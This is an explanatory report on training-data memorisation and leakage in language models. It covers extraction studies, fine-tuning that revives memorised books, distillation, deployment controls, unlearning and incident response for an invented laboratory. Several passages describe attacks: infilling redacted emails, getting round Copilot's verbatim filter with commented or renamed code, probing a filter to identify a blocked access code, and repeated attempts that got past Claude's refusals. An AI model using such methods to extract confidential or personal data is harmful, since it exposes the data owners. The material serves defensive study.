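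Prompting the model often fails to recover training text, because one wrong token near the start can make the rest of the answer diverge from it. Li and Wang look for points where an answer may have gone wrong and try other continuations from there. They then compare the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and an ordinary model assign to each continuation. If the fine-tuned model's is much higher, the text probably came from the fine-tuning data.

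On average, this method improved the reconstruction of missing text by 9.96% over simple prompting and by 5.73% over an older attack. These percentages compare methods and don't measure how much of the dataset was recovered. Li and Wang also used the recovered pairs to train new models, with gains of 9.41% and 11.52%. A competitor might care more about this use, since it wants the model's abilities and doesn't need the exact wording.

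Li and Wang propose a defence that made their attack fail while changing the model's performance by no more than 3%. They designed it against their own attack, so a company would need to test it against others. Their study covers models in which fine-tuning adjusts every weight, not the small adapters that many companies use.

Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so an attacker can prompt them with the text on both sides of the missing data. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two of these models on 10,000 Enron emails and assumed that the attacker had a copy of the emails with the personal data blanked out. Having the models fill in the blanks recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as giving them only the text before each blank. One of the models,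 LLaDA-8B, recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. A left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone, but it did better than LLaDA-8B when the attack also used the text that followed.

A company that trains on original documents should therefore be careful about giving redacted copies to a court or publishing them, because a reader with access to the model may be able to recover what the company removed.

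### Fine-tuning that brings back memorised text

A customer who fine-tunes a model can change how readily it reproduces its earlier training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a plausible job for a writing assistant. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami. When given summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other writers, the models reproduced text from those books as well.

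Liu and colleagues collected 100 answers for each passage. They calculated what share of a book's words appeared in matches of at least five words, after discarding matches that the summary contained. The highest shares were between 85% and 90%, and the average in the Murakami experiment was 48.5%. The longest unbroken match in any of their experiments with the three models was over 460 words.

The Murakami novels could not have supplied the other writers' text. Fine-tuning on out-of-copyright books extracted about as much, while fine-tuning on artificial stories extracted far less. Tests on Llama 3.1 405B, which has public weights, suggest that tuning models to follow instructions probably made them less likely to recite the books without removing the text from their weights. Before instruction tuning, Llama's coverage by the same measure reached 92%. Instruction tuning reduced this to between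 10.5% and 24.5%, and the researchers' fine-tuning raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Salerno and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they fine-tuned the largest StarCoder2 model, the share of its original training passages that it could complete fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. But they started with a model that continued text freely, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly started with models that had learned not to recite. The Llama results fit both findings, since fine-tuning restored much but not all of the lost coverage.

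Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could revive memorised data. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 leaked personal information from its original training data. Their new claim is about scale, and the evidence for it is weaker.

The main problem is that the coverage figure counts short matches along with long ones, so a high figure does not show that a model reproduced long passages. Five words in a row can match a book by coincidence. The 2023 study of ChatGPT required about 38 words, and Ahmed and colleagues required 100. To estimate the effect of chance, Liu and colleagues compared books with text the models had written from summaries of unrelated books. Average coverage in that comparison was 11.1%, so coincidence alone does not explain an average of 48.5%.

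That comparison doesn't account for the help the models got from their prompts. Each summary was about half as long as the passage it described, named the characters and followed the order of the original. Suppose a novel contains the words "Nadia left the keys on the kitchen table", and the summary mentions that Nadia, on her way out, put her keys down on a table in the kitchen. A good writer could produce the original sentence from that summary without having read the book. The researchers discarded any run of five words that also appeared in the summary, but these two sentences share no such run.

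Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that resembled their passages more closely led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. However, they looked only at the longest match for each passage, so the result is reassuring about long matches but provides little evidence about short ones, which also count towards the coverage. A better check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

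Even if every match were genuine, a customer would not get a readable book. The matches are scattered across 100 answers per passage and mixed with invented text, so the customer would need the original to pick them out, as well as to write the summaries. Generating 100 versions of a 100,000-token book takes 10 million tokens, which costs $150 at OpenAI's list price of $15 per million for output from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. That is several times the price of the book.

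These objections do not account for the longest matches, because rearranging a summary would not reproduce hundreds of consecutive words. Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment on Enron's email addresses also supports the basic finding and had a better control, because their model never produced any of the invented addresses. Training on harmless data can make a model reproduce memorised text, but it remains uncertain how much of a typical book it will reproduce.

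For a company that sells fine-tuning, the possibility of even one such leak matters more than the average amount leaked, because a customer who wants the laboratory's finding about training needs only one correct sentence rather than 85% of a book. As with the Enron addresses, checking customers' training files would not prevent such a leak. If a model refuses to reveal a secret before release, that is also weak evidence that it will refuse after a customer has trained it. The company can fine-tune its own model on several harmless datasets and repeat its leakage tests on each version before deciding whether to restrict the service.

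Customers may also receive text they did not ask for. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a summary of one passage, it often reproduced a different passage from the same book. Such passages made up 39.9% of its matches longer than 20 words, and they tended to resemble the summary in meaning. A question about one internal project might likewise lead a model to reproduce text from a related project that the customer had never heard of.

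### Leaks to users who were not looking for them

A model may also reveal a secret to a user who wasn't looking for it. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, call this "unintentional disclosure". They use "malicious disclosure" when an attacker uses partial knowledge of the training data to obtain a secret. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026), similarly use "extraction" when the user intends to obtain a copy and "regurgitation" when the model produces one regardless of the user's intent.

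Rabin and colleagues tested two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for unintentional and malicious disclosure of sensitive information. They searched the code in the training data for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys. To test for unintentional disclosure, they gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics tasks and checked whether the answers contained any of these items. To test for malicious disclosure, they gave the models code from the training data with the sensitive item removed, and counted a success only if the model supplied that exact item.

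The newer release had trained on code with 91% fewer samples containing email addresses and 65% fewer containing secret keys, but 16% more containing phone numbers, which its developers had apparently not filtered. With ten attempts at each task, the rate of unintentional disclosure fell from 0.54% to 0.1%. The rate of malicious disclosure rose from about 1.9% to 2.41%, so a company would have needed to measure both rates to judge the effect of the update.

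The two releases differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. There were also only a few dozen leaks among several thousand malicious queries. The search for phone numbers matched any 11-digit number beginning with 1, so some matches may not have been phone numbers.

Even a low rate of unintentional disclosure can produce many leaks in a heavily used model. With one attempt per task, the rate in the OLMo tests was at most 0.05%. If each of the laboratory's 5,000 users sent 100 requests a day, that rate would produce up to 250 leaks a day. Many would be harmless, and most users would not notice them. But an engineer who accepted a suggestion containing a real password could save it in a new file, which could then enter the next training dataset.

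### From public books to private files

None of these studies recovered a company's secrets from a model trained on its internal data. The results for famous books probably overstate the risk for a typical private file, because people quote and copy famous books all over the internet, while a design document may exist in only one folder. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads had higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

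Models may not need such wide repetition. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections of roughly 4 trillion tokens each for the longest matches from every book. About 13% of the matches over 150 words appeared in neither collection, even when the search ignored capitalisation and punctuation. The models probably learned these passages from complete copies of the books rather than scattered quotations. Nobody outside the companies knows how many copies the training data contained.

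Some private text is also repeated many times within one company. The laboratory's access code appears in 160 configuration files, and the model could memorise it even if none of them were on the web. Salerno and colleagues' results for repeated code are more relevant here than those for books, but they come from a small dataset that the models went through three times. Three copies of a text would have much less effect among a trillion tokens. Their recovery rates are therefore a better guide for a company that fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own files than for the laboratory's mid-training run.

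Outsiders also lack the opening text that these attacks relied on, because few people know how an internal file begins, whereas anyone can look up the first sentence of a novel. An outsider could still guess the opening of a file that starts with a standard copyright notice or a common list of settings. If the model had memorised the rest of the file well enough, that guess could be enough to extract a lot of text. The longest passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, or about 12,000 tokens, which is longer than the 10,000-token source file considered earlier.

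Each of these research teams confirmed its results against a copy of the original. An outsider without one may not recognise internal text when they obtain it. If a model produces a plausible internal function, for example, they can't tell whether the company wrote it or the model made it up. Credentials are an exception, because an outsider can try a key on the service that issued it.

Li and Wang's comparison of two models would help an outsider narrow the possibilities if the laboratory sold one version trained on internal data and another trained without it. A safeguard can also confirm a guess. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was about to reproduce a book, it often returned an empty answer with a notice that named the title. If a filter for internal documents gave a similar notice, the user would know that the blocked text was genuine.

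The same difficulty limits what we can infer from the absence of public cases. A customer may already have received a piece of internal code and assumed the model made it up. A researcher who suspected a leak could prove it only with the company's help.

Employees are much better placed than outsiders to extract internal data. They can guess how an internal file begins, and they can often check an output against code they are allowed to read. The recovery rates in these studies are therefore a more realistic guide to what an employee without access to the folder of unreleased results could extract than to what a member of the public could.

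## Deciding who may use the model and what it may output

Google reportedly does not allow the public release of models trained on its internal code. The Information reported this in *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models*, citing unnamed people at the company, and other outlets summarised the article in April 2026. According to those summaries, the internal models can still help improve models that Google does release.

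The summaries differ on the reason for the rule. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* cites the trade secrets in the models. The Decoder cites how different Google's code looks from the public code used to train general coding models. McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* gives no reason. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson on how widely staff use the internal tools, but not on the rule.

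Google's reason for the rule affects how far the rule should reach. If Google wants to protect trade secrets, it also has to worry about what an internal model writes for a public one. An internal model may instead be a poor product for outsiders, if the only issue is that Google's code is unusual. The model's lower score on competitive programming after training on internal code fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. The summaries also leave open whether Google tested the models for memorised code, and whether the rule covers access through an interface as well as publication of the weights.

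### How an internal model can influence a public one

None of the summaries explains how the internal models help. An internal model could write or label training examples for a public model, or review the code that engineers use to train it.

The invented laboratory would use the internal model as a writer by collecting prompts, having the model answer them, discarding poor answers and training the public model on the rest. The access code would pass to the public model only if the internal model wrote it, the checks missed it and the public model memorised it. Suppose the internal model writes ten million examples, one in 100,000 contains the code, and the checks miss them all. The public model would then train on 100 copies of the code, even though nobody had given that model any internal files.

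The internal model might label training data for the public model by choosing the better of two answers. Each choice carries at most one bit, so this is a poor way to pass on a 20-bit code that appears in neither answer. The finding that a learning rate of 0.0031 works unusually well, for example, could pass more easily. The internal model may more often choose training scripts that use this value, and reinforcement learning on its choices would make the public model more likely to write such scripts.

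A review of the public model's training code carries less risk. A finding from the review can improve the model's training without being encoded in its weights, as long as the review comments and the code stay out of its training data.

### Whether memorised text passes to a student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the same passages, and fine-tuned a second model of that size in the ordinary way.

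The teacher could reproduce 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. In another run, the student was trained on text that the teacher generated when given the first 50 tokens of each passage, and it inherited 50 passages.

These results are encouraging because both students were more directly exposed to the private text than the laboratory's public model would be. One trained on the passages themselves, and the other on continuations of their openings. But the dataset contained no duplicate passages, so the experiment provides little evidence about a code that appears in 160 files.

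Older translation models produced the opposite result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations and compared them with models of the same size trained on the original translations. The students reproduced the originals word for word 3.4% more often, in relative terms. They were also 57% more likely to have memorised a reproduced translation well enough to produce it from three-quarters of the source sentence or less. Yet the teacher's output contained only 18.4% of the original translations.

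In both experiments, the student's training drew on the same texts as the teacher's. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, came closer to the laboratory's situation by training teachers on 5,500 examples and students on 5,500 different ones. They tested six distillation methods, with teachers of up to 7 billion parameters. Given one of the teacher's training examples and one unseen example, a membership test on the student could score the training example higher 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

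A student model can therefore carry traces of data it never saw, but detecting a trace is much easier than recovering the text. Zhang and colleagues also report a figure of 11.35% for memorised text. They describe it once as the share of the teacher's memorised samples that the student had also memorised, and once as the share for which both models reproduced the same number of tokens. The second description could include samples that neither model reproduced much of, so the figure is not a reliable extraction rate.

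The teacher's written output can reveal information about its training data even before a student trains on it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews or news articles that included planted test records, called canaries, then had it write new reviews or articles. An attacker who saw only the new texts could rank a planted record above an absent one 71% of the time for reviews and 66% for news. A canary had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the texts as from the model itself.

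Highly unusual canaries rarely left a trace in the generated text, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to lead the model to write anything like them. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending left clearer traces. The laboratory's configuration files also begin with routine settings and end with a random code, so the laboratory should not assume that the code is too unusual to appear in generated text.

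### Why an insight might pass when text does not

A research finding can affect many of a model's outputs, whereas an access code matters only in a few contexts. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared two properties that differ in a similar way. Some teacher models had trained on a science benchmark, and others had learned to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular number. Student models with up to about 4 billion parameters then trained on unrelated text or number sequences from these teachers.

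Benchmark knowledge passed from teacher to student models through the teacher's answers to general questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest student scored 31.3% when its teacher had trained on the benchmark and 26.3% when the teacher had not.

Students trained on number sequences also improved, but the evidence for GPQA is weak. The smallest student gained 3.5 percentage points from the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and 2.0 from the other teacher's, a difference of three questions out of 198 in a single run. On an easier science test, the gap was almost 9 points, though students from another model family barely improved on that test.

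Students trained on the teacher's text did not learn the refusal rule. They refused 1.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 2.2% for models that had not been distilled. Students trained to match the teacher's token probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and 85.5% in the most extreme case. The access code might likewise reach a student through token probabilities even if it doesn't through ordinary text, though Mansurov and colleagues did not test secrets of this kind.

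Experiments on much smaller networks also suggest that a model's output probabilities contain information about memorised data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025), a teacher network memorised points with random labels from three classes. A student network trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points classified about 50% of the remaining points correctly, against about 30% for a student trained only on the labels. Because the labels were random, the extra accuracy must have come from what the teacher had memorised. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) found that students could learn a teacher's memorised canaries from synthetic images that looked nothing like the private ones.

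Hidden signals of this kind may be less of a problem in practice. Earlier research found that a teacher model instructed to love cats could pass the preference to a student model through number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this happened only when training adjusted a small adapter rather than all the student's weights. Even then, the effect usually disappeared if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

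If the internal model writes training scripts with a learning rate of 0.0031, a public model trained on those scripts can learn the laboratory's finding from the ordinary code, without any hidden signal. A search for copied text would find nothing unusual. The laboratory can lower this risk by never asking the internal model to write or judge examples about AI training, and by passing on its text without its probabilities. It should still test the public model as if it had been trained on internal data.

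### Separate models for different clearance levels

The most dependable control on a deployed model is to give each user a model trained only on data that user may read. The laboratory could train a general model on data that all 5,000 users may open. It could then train an adapter on the folder of unreleased results and load it only for the 40 researchers with access to that folder. The other 4,960 users could not extract the folder's contents with any prompt, provided no copies remained in the general data.

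Training a separate model for each combination of permissions becomes impractical as the number of restricted projects grows. Ten projects allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The laboratory could instead train one adapter per project, which would require only ten, and could withdraw a researcher's access to an adapter within minutes when they leave the project. It would still need a way to combine adapters for someone who works on several projects.

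### Limits on queries, probabilities and fine-tuning

Limiting the number of answers each account can get slows down a search for a rare string. At 100 answers a day, the 2,302 attempts calculated earlier for a string that appears once in a thousand answers would take about 23 days with one account, or one day with about 23 accounts. The limit has to count answers rather than requests, because one request may return several answers.

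The same limit would barely protect the audit finding from the earlier example. That finding appeared in 30 of 200 answers to an open question about training. At that rate, a user has a 91% chance of seeing it within 15 answers.

Withholding token probabilities means a search needs many more samples, because users must estimate the probabilities by counting outputs. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a user needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an output at least once if its probability is 1%. Estimating smaller probabilities reliably takes far more samples.

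Showing users the model's probabilities can also expose a code that they would almost never see by chance. Suppose the model gives each correct digit of the six-digit access code a probability of 0.12 and each wrong digit 0.098. Random sampling would produce the full code about three times in a million attempts. A user who knows the preceding words and can see the probabilities could find it in six requests by choosing the most likely digit each time. Turning off random sampling would reveal the code in one request, so the laboratory would have to withhold that setting too.

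The extraction studies showed that a customer's fine-tuning can bring back memorised text even when the customer's data is harmless. The laboratory could offer fine-tuning only on a model that never trained on internal data. If it offers fine-tuning on a model that did, it should calculate how likely each customer's version is to output each secret on its high-risk list before allowing that version to be used. This check would miss any secret that is not on the list.

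### Refusal training and output filters

Developers can train a model to decline requests for private information. Anthropic trains Claude with written principles, one of which is to choose the response with the least private or confidential information belonging to others. The company says this trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training, even if prompted, but gives no figures for how often that works. In the study of extracted books, repeated attempts got past an older Claude model's refusals.

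Refusal training works better for the access code than for the finding. A model can learn to recognise requests for passwords, but a question about learning rates looks harmless. To teach the model to withhold the finding, the laboratory would probably have to describe it in the training examples, which would add more copies of it late in training.

A filter checks the model's output. In 2022, GitHub Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested whether near-copies would pass this filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. With the option on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers put a comment symbol before each line of the prompt, or gave the variables French names, Copilot reproduced the function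 in the new style.

Ippolito and colleagues also built a stricter filter. Before the model added a token, a program checked whether that token would complete a run of text from the training data. If so, the model had to choose a different token. The program stored only runs of ten tokens that occurred more than once, which took 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte dataset. The filter blocked every stored run, but models still produced near-copies by changing the spacing, misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and". A secret that occurred only once would not have been in the filter.

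Later measurements confirm that near-copies are a large part of the problem. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, they could extract 2.57% exactly or nearly exactly, but only 1.42% exactly. A test for exact copies would therefore have missed about 45% of the extractable passages. For some passages in their experiments, the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near-copy was over 85%. Text matching performed even worse in Meta's tests of functional memorisation.

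The laboratory could have its filter block the access code itself, but this might reveal it. A user could ask the model to repeat lists of 1,000 six-digit numbers and see which list it failed to repeat. At most 1,000 requests would cover every possible code, and about ten more would identify the blocked one. Changing the code would be safer than filtering it.

### What still works if the weights get out

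Most of these controls are in the provider's software rather than the model, so they do not restrict anyone who steals the weights or downloads published ones.

| Control | Access code | Research finding | After theft or publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models by clearance | Full protection from users whose model never trained on it | The same | Still works for any model that never trained on the secret |
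| Query limits | Slow a search | Little effect | No effect |
| Withholding probabilities | Makes a search much longer | Little effect | No effect |
| Restricting fine-tuning | Stops customers from bringing it back this way | The same | No effect |
| Refusal training | Works until someone gets past it | Works only if the model recognises the finding | Further training can undo it |
| Exact-match filter | Works only if it lists the code, and may then reveal it | Paraphrases pass | No effect |

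Cleaning the data and training with differential privacy still help if the weights are stolen, because they affect what the weights contain. The laboratory should therefore consider those measures and tests of the weights when it plans for theft or decides whether to publish the weights.

### Three options for the invented laboratory

Keeping the model inside the company does not make it safe to give to all 5,000 employees. If the finding appears in 15% of answers to an open question, the 4,960 employees without access to the unreleased results can obtain the finding as easily as the public could. The laboratory would have to restrict this model to the 40 cleared researchers and train a general model without their folder.

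Before giving the general model to everyone, the laboratory needs evidence that all users are allowed to read the model's training data and that staff have changed every known credential. Tests that imitate an employee who knows project names and file layouts must also show that the model assigns restricted secrets no higher probability than comparable invented ones. The laboratory must also protect the weights from theft and check code written by the model for internal material before publishing it.

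To offer the public access through an interface, the laboratory would need the same evidence for everything the public is not allowed to know. It should also test the complete service, including its filters and limits, using many accounts and prompts that ask for near-copies and paraphrases. If it sells fine-tuning, it has to repeat the tests on versions fine-tuned on harmless data.

A small test that finds no leaks is not enough for a popular service. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still leak up to 1,000 times a day even if 30,000 test requests produced no leaks. Showing that the rate is below one leak a day would take about 30 million test requests without a leak, and software would have to check the answers.

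The laboratory would have to show that the model reveals the finding no more often than an equally capable model trained without internal data. The current model fails that test, as the audit example showed, and query limits and exact-match filters would not make it pass. The laboratory could offer the public a different model, trained without internal data. If the internal model had written or labelled any of the public model's training examples, the laboratory could run the same comparison on the public model.

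Publishing the weights removes every control in the provider's software, so the tests have to use the methods available to someone who has stolen the weights. Testers would calculate the probability the model assigns to each known secret, rank all possible values of short secrets, fine-tune the model on harmless data and add noise to its weights. The laboratory can change the access code before publication so that the memorised one no longer works. It would also need evidence that the training data contained no personal data, source code or findings that must stay confidential.

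Tests alone can't provide that evidence, because they cover only known secrets and current extraction methods. A differential privacy guarantee could help with secrets that appear in very few training sequences, but it would not cover a finding explained in many documents. The laboratory should therefore keep the weights of this model private unless it is willing to publish the finding and everything else in the data that it can't cancel. It could not recall released weights if someone later found a better way to extract data from them.

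## Responding when a model has memorised a secret

Tests can miss a memorised secret, so a company needs a plan for what to do if it finds one in a model that people already use. *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, a guide from the law firm Venable prompted by the Claude Code leak, puts containment before public statements. It tells companies to stop the spread, preserve evidence, work out what leaked and replace exposed credentials. The guide covers leaked files. If the secret leaks from a model's weights, the company also has to prove where the text came from and find every other model that may have learned it.

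### Confirming the leak

Suppose one engineer at the invented laboratory reports that the internal model has printed the access code, and another reports that it recommends a learning rate of 0.0031, which only 40 researchers should know. The laboratory should save the prompts, the outputs, the model's version and settings, and the session logs, because a later update may make the outputs impossible to reproduce. These records contain the secrets, so they belong in restricted storage and must stay out of the next training dataset.

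Staff then compare the outputs with the originals. They should not check the outputs in a search engine or another company's chatbot, because doing so could cause a second leak. To show that the text came from the weights, they repeat the prompts in a fresh session without tools and apply the audit's controls for guessing.

A match in the logs can be a coincidence. If users have received three million random six-digit numbers, about three will equal the access code by chance. The laboratory can calculate the probability that the model gives the code after each prompt that produced a match. A probability near one in a million suggests chance, while one in a thousand suggests memorisation.

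The logs also help to estimate how far a secret has spread. Suppose 5,000 users each send 100 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 asks how to improve a training run. If 15% of the answers to those requests contain the finding, as in the earlier audit, it appears in about 75 answers a day, or 2,250 in a 30-day month. Staff would need to search the logs for paraphrases of the finding as well as for the number in it.

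Venable recommends sorting leaked material into copyrighted work, trade secrets, credentials and personal or regulated data, because each needs a different response. For example, if personal data leaks, the company may have to notify regulators or the people affected.

### Revoking the code and restricting the model

The laboratory should change the access code as soon as it knows that the reported code works, without waiting to learn where it came from. Staff should then check that the lock rejects the old code and search the entry records for anyone who used it while it was exposed. The model may still produce the old code, but that code will no longer open the lock.

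If the model memorised a code that appeared in 160 files, it may also have memorised passwords that appeared equally often. The laboratory can search the training data for those passwords and change them too.

The laboratory cannot revoke the finding in this way. It can only limit how many more people learn it, so it should restrict the model to the 40 cleared researchers and give everyone else an earlier version trained without the finding. If it has no such version, it can block questions about AI training, though the filter will miss some.

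### Finding related models and copies

The laboratory next lists every model that could have learned the secret. The list starts from the last checkpoint saved before the secret entered the training data. It includes all later checkpoints, compressed versions of them, versions fine-tuned for particular teams or customers, and models trained on the outputs of any of these. Staff test each model separately, because a secret that one version no longer reveals may be easy to extract from another.

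The secret may also be stored outside the weights. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), an article by a lawyer and a patent agent at Venable, points out that agent systems may keep memory, logs, embeddings and summaries between sessions. If the laboratory replaces the model but leaves the secret in an agent's memory, the new model can read it and repeat it.

If someone has posted the model's output online, the company can ask the website to remove it. Venable advises listing the exact web addresses and files in the request, and notes that Anthropic's first takedown requests after the Claude Code leak were too broad. Venable also warns companies not to "confuse takedown with recovery", since people who read the post before it was removed still know what it said.

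### How unlearning works

For the models that remain, the laboratory can filter outputs, change the weights or retrain. Filtering leaves the secret in the weights. Unlearning is an attempt to change the weights so that the model behaves as if the secret had never been in its training data, without the cost of repeating the training.

The simplest method reverses ordinary training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on a text, and this method adjusts them to raise it:

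new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the penalty on the target text

Used alone, this damages the model's other abilities, because the same weights help to predict other text. Developers therefore usually combine two aims and minimise

penalty on text to keep − λ × penalty on target text

where λ sets how strongly the program pushes the target text away.

The penalty on the target has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when a correct digit has a probability of 0.1, 6.9 at 0.001 and 13.8 at one in a million, so the program can always improve its score by lowering the probability further. Lowering it too far can reveal the secret again. If each correct digit of the access code ends with a probability of 0.001, the full code has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, far below that of any code the model has never seen. A thief with the weights could rank all million codes and try the least likely one.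 An audit that looked only for high exposure would miss this, because the code's exposure would be 0, the lowest possible. Each correct digit should end with a probability of 0.1, as it would have in a model that had never seen the code.

A second method trains the model to give a substitute answer, such as a refusal or a random code, after the words that used to lead to the access code. Using a different random code in each example spreads the probability across all codes. If the same false code were repeated, the model would memorise it. With this method the penalty has a lower limit, so training has a natural place to stop.

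This method trains the model on particular prompts, so the model may stop giving the code after the words in the configuration file but still give it after an agent's notes. To suppress the finding, the laboratory would need substitute answers to every kind of question that might reveal it, including requests to write training code. A false learning rate would also make the model's advice worse, as it would in rewritten training data.

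The third method edits internal representations. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers that the next layer uses. The developer picks a layer and trains the model so that text about the secret produces a meaningless list there, while other text produces nearly the same list as before. If h is the layer's list after unlearning, h₀ the list before it and r a fixed random list, the program minimises

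‖h(target text) − r‖² + λ × ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here λ sets how strongly the program protects other text. Later layers then have little information to use when the subject comes up. A related approach looks for the weights that hold a fact and changes only those. This is difficult because, as Lemley and Cooper describe, even the people who build a model usually don't know what information it has retained or where.

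### Whether the secret comes back

All three methods are judged by the model's later behaviour, but a model can stop producing a text that its weights still encode. Bloomberg Government states that people have partly recovered supposedly unlearned content, though it cites no study. Lemley and Cooper think that removing information entirely from an existing model is very difficult, perhaps impossible, and warn that trying can harm the model in unexpected ways.

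In experiments described earlier, further fine-tuning and random noise in the weights each brought back text that a model had stopped producing. Nobody had tried to erase that text, so the effects of an unlearning method might be harder to reverse. But the laboratory should assume that its own unlearning is just as easy to reverse until a test shows otherwise.

The laboratory can run such a test with the planted codes from the audit. Suppose it planted 64 codes, each repeated 64 times, and the model memorised them. The laboratory copies the model, unlearns all 64 codes in the copy, and then trains the copy again on 32 of them. Because the codes are random, training on these 32 reveals nothing about the other 32. If unlearning erased the other 32, their median exposure should stay at about 1, the value for codes the model never saw. If the median rises to 10, those codes were still in the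 weights, and training on similar records made them accessible again. The laboratory should also inspect the bottom of the rankings, for the reason given above.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. To make a model cheaper to run, companies often store each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a few allowed values, such as 16 values for four bits. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved one weight from 0.38 to 0.36. Both round to 0.4, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. This is most likely with unlearning methods that change the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities. The laboratory therefore has to repeat its tests on every compressed version it uses, as well as on the original.

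### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Retraining avoids these doubts if the laboratory starts from weights that were never trained on the secret and removes every copy from the data. Bloomberg Government calls retraining or rebuilding on clean data the closest remedy to deletion, and cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Those figures are for training a model from scratch, and a company that added its internal data in mid-training and kept the checkpoint from just before that stage would have much less training to repeat.

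For the laboratory, a second mid-training run takes 6 × 10²³ operations. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it lasts

6 × 10²³ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $1.3 million. The laboratory must then repeat the later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety tests, which could take longer than the run. Storing the checkpoint is cheap by comparison. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 200 gigabytes, plus several times as much for the records needed to resume training.

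Checkpoints saved during mid-training rarely help with a repeated secret. If the 160 files that contain the access code are spread at random through the trillion tokens, the first appears after about 6 billion tokens on average. The chance that a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through the run comes before all of them is 0.9¹⁶⁰, or about 5 in 100 million. The laboratory would therefore have to restart mid-training from the beginning.

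The laboratory could prepare for having to remove its most sensitive folder by training on it last. If that folder filled the final 5% of the run, removing it would mean repeating only about two hours of training. However, a model may memorise late data more strongly, so this plan makes a leak quicker to repair but possibly more likely. Training a separate adapter on the folder is better still, because the laboratory can delete the adapter without retraining anything else.

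| Response | Computation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A check on each output | The secret stays in the weights |
| Unlearning on 100 million tokens | About 6 × 10¹⁹ operations | The secret may return after further training or compression |
| Retraining from before mid-training | About 6 × 10²³ operations | Any copies that cleaning missed, and every old copy of the weights |

The new model needs a full audit, since removing some records can make a model reveal others. The finding might justify retraining, but the access code does not, because changing it has already made it harmless. If competitors are likely to discover the finding independently within six months, and retraining and testing take two, the laboratory gains about four months of protection. That is worthwhile only if the finding has not already spread too widely. In the meantime, a filter and restricted access are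 useful. Unlearning suits a model that stays inside the company better than one whose weights outsiders will receive.

### Whether a memorised secret is still a trade secret

Trade secret law can protect a finding itself, while copyright protects the expression in a text or program, not the ideas behind it. Setting a learning rate to 0.0031 therefore doesn't infringe copyright, even if the value came from someone else's code. Copyright may not cover all of the laboratory's code, since the law firm Venable advises that US law gives no copyright in code written largely by AI, although human selection and editing may qualify. Secrecy may be the only protection for much of what agents write in research sessions.

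Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, as Venable summarises it, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. The Act also excludes information that others could readily ascertain by proper means.

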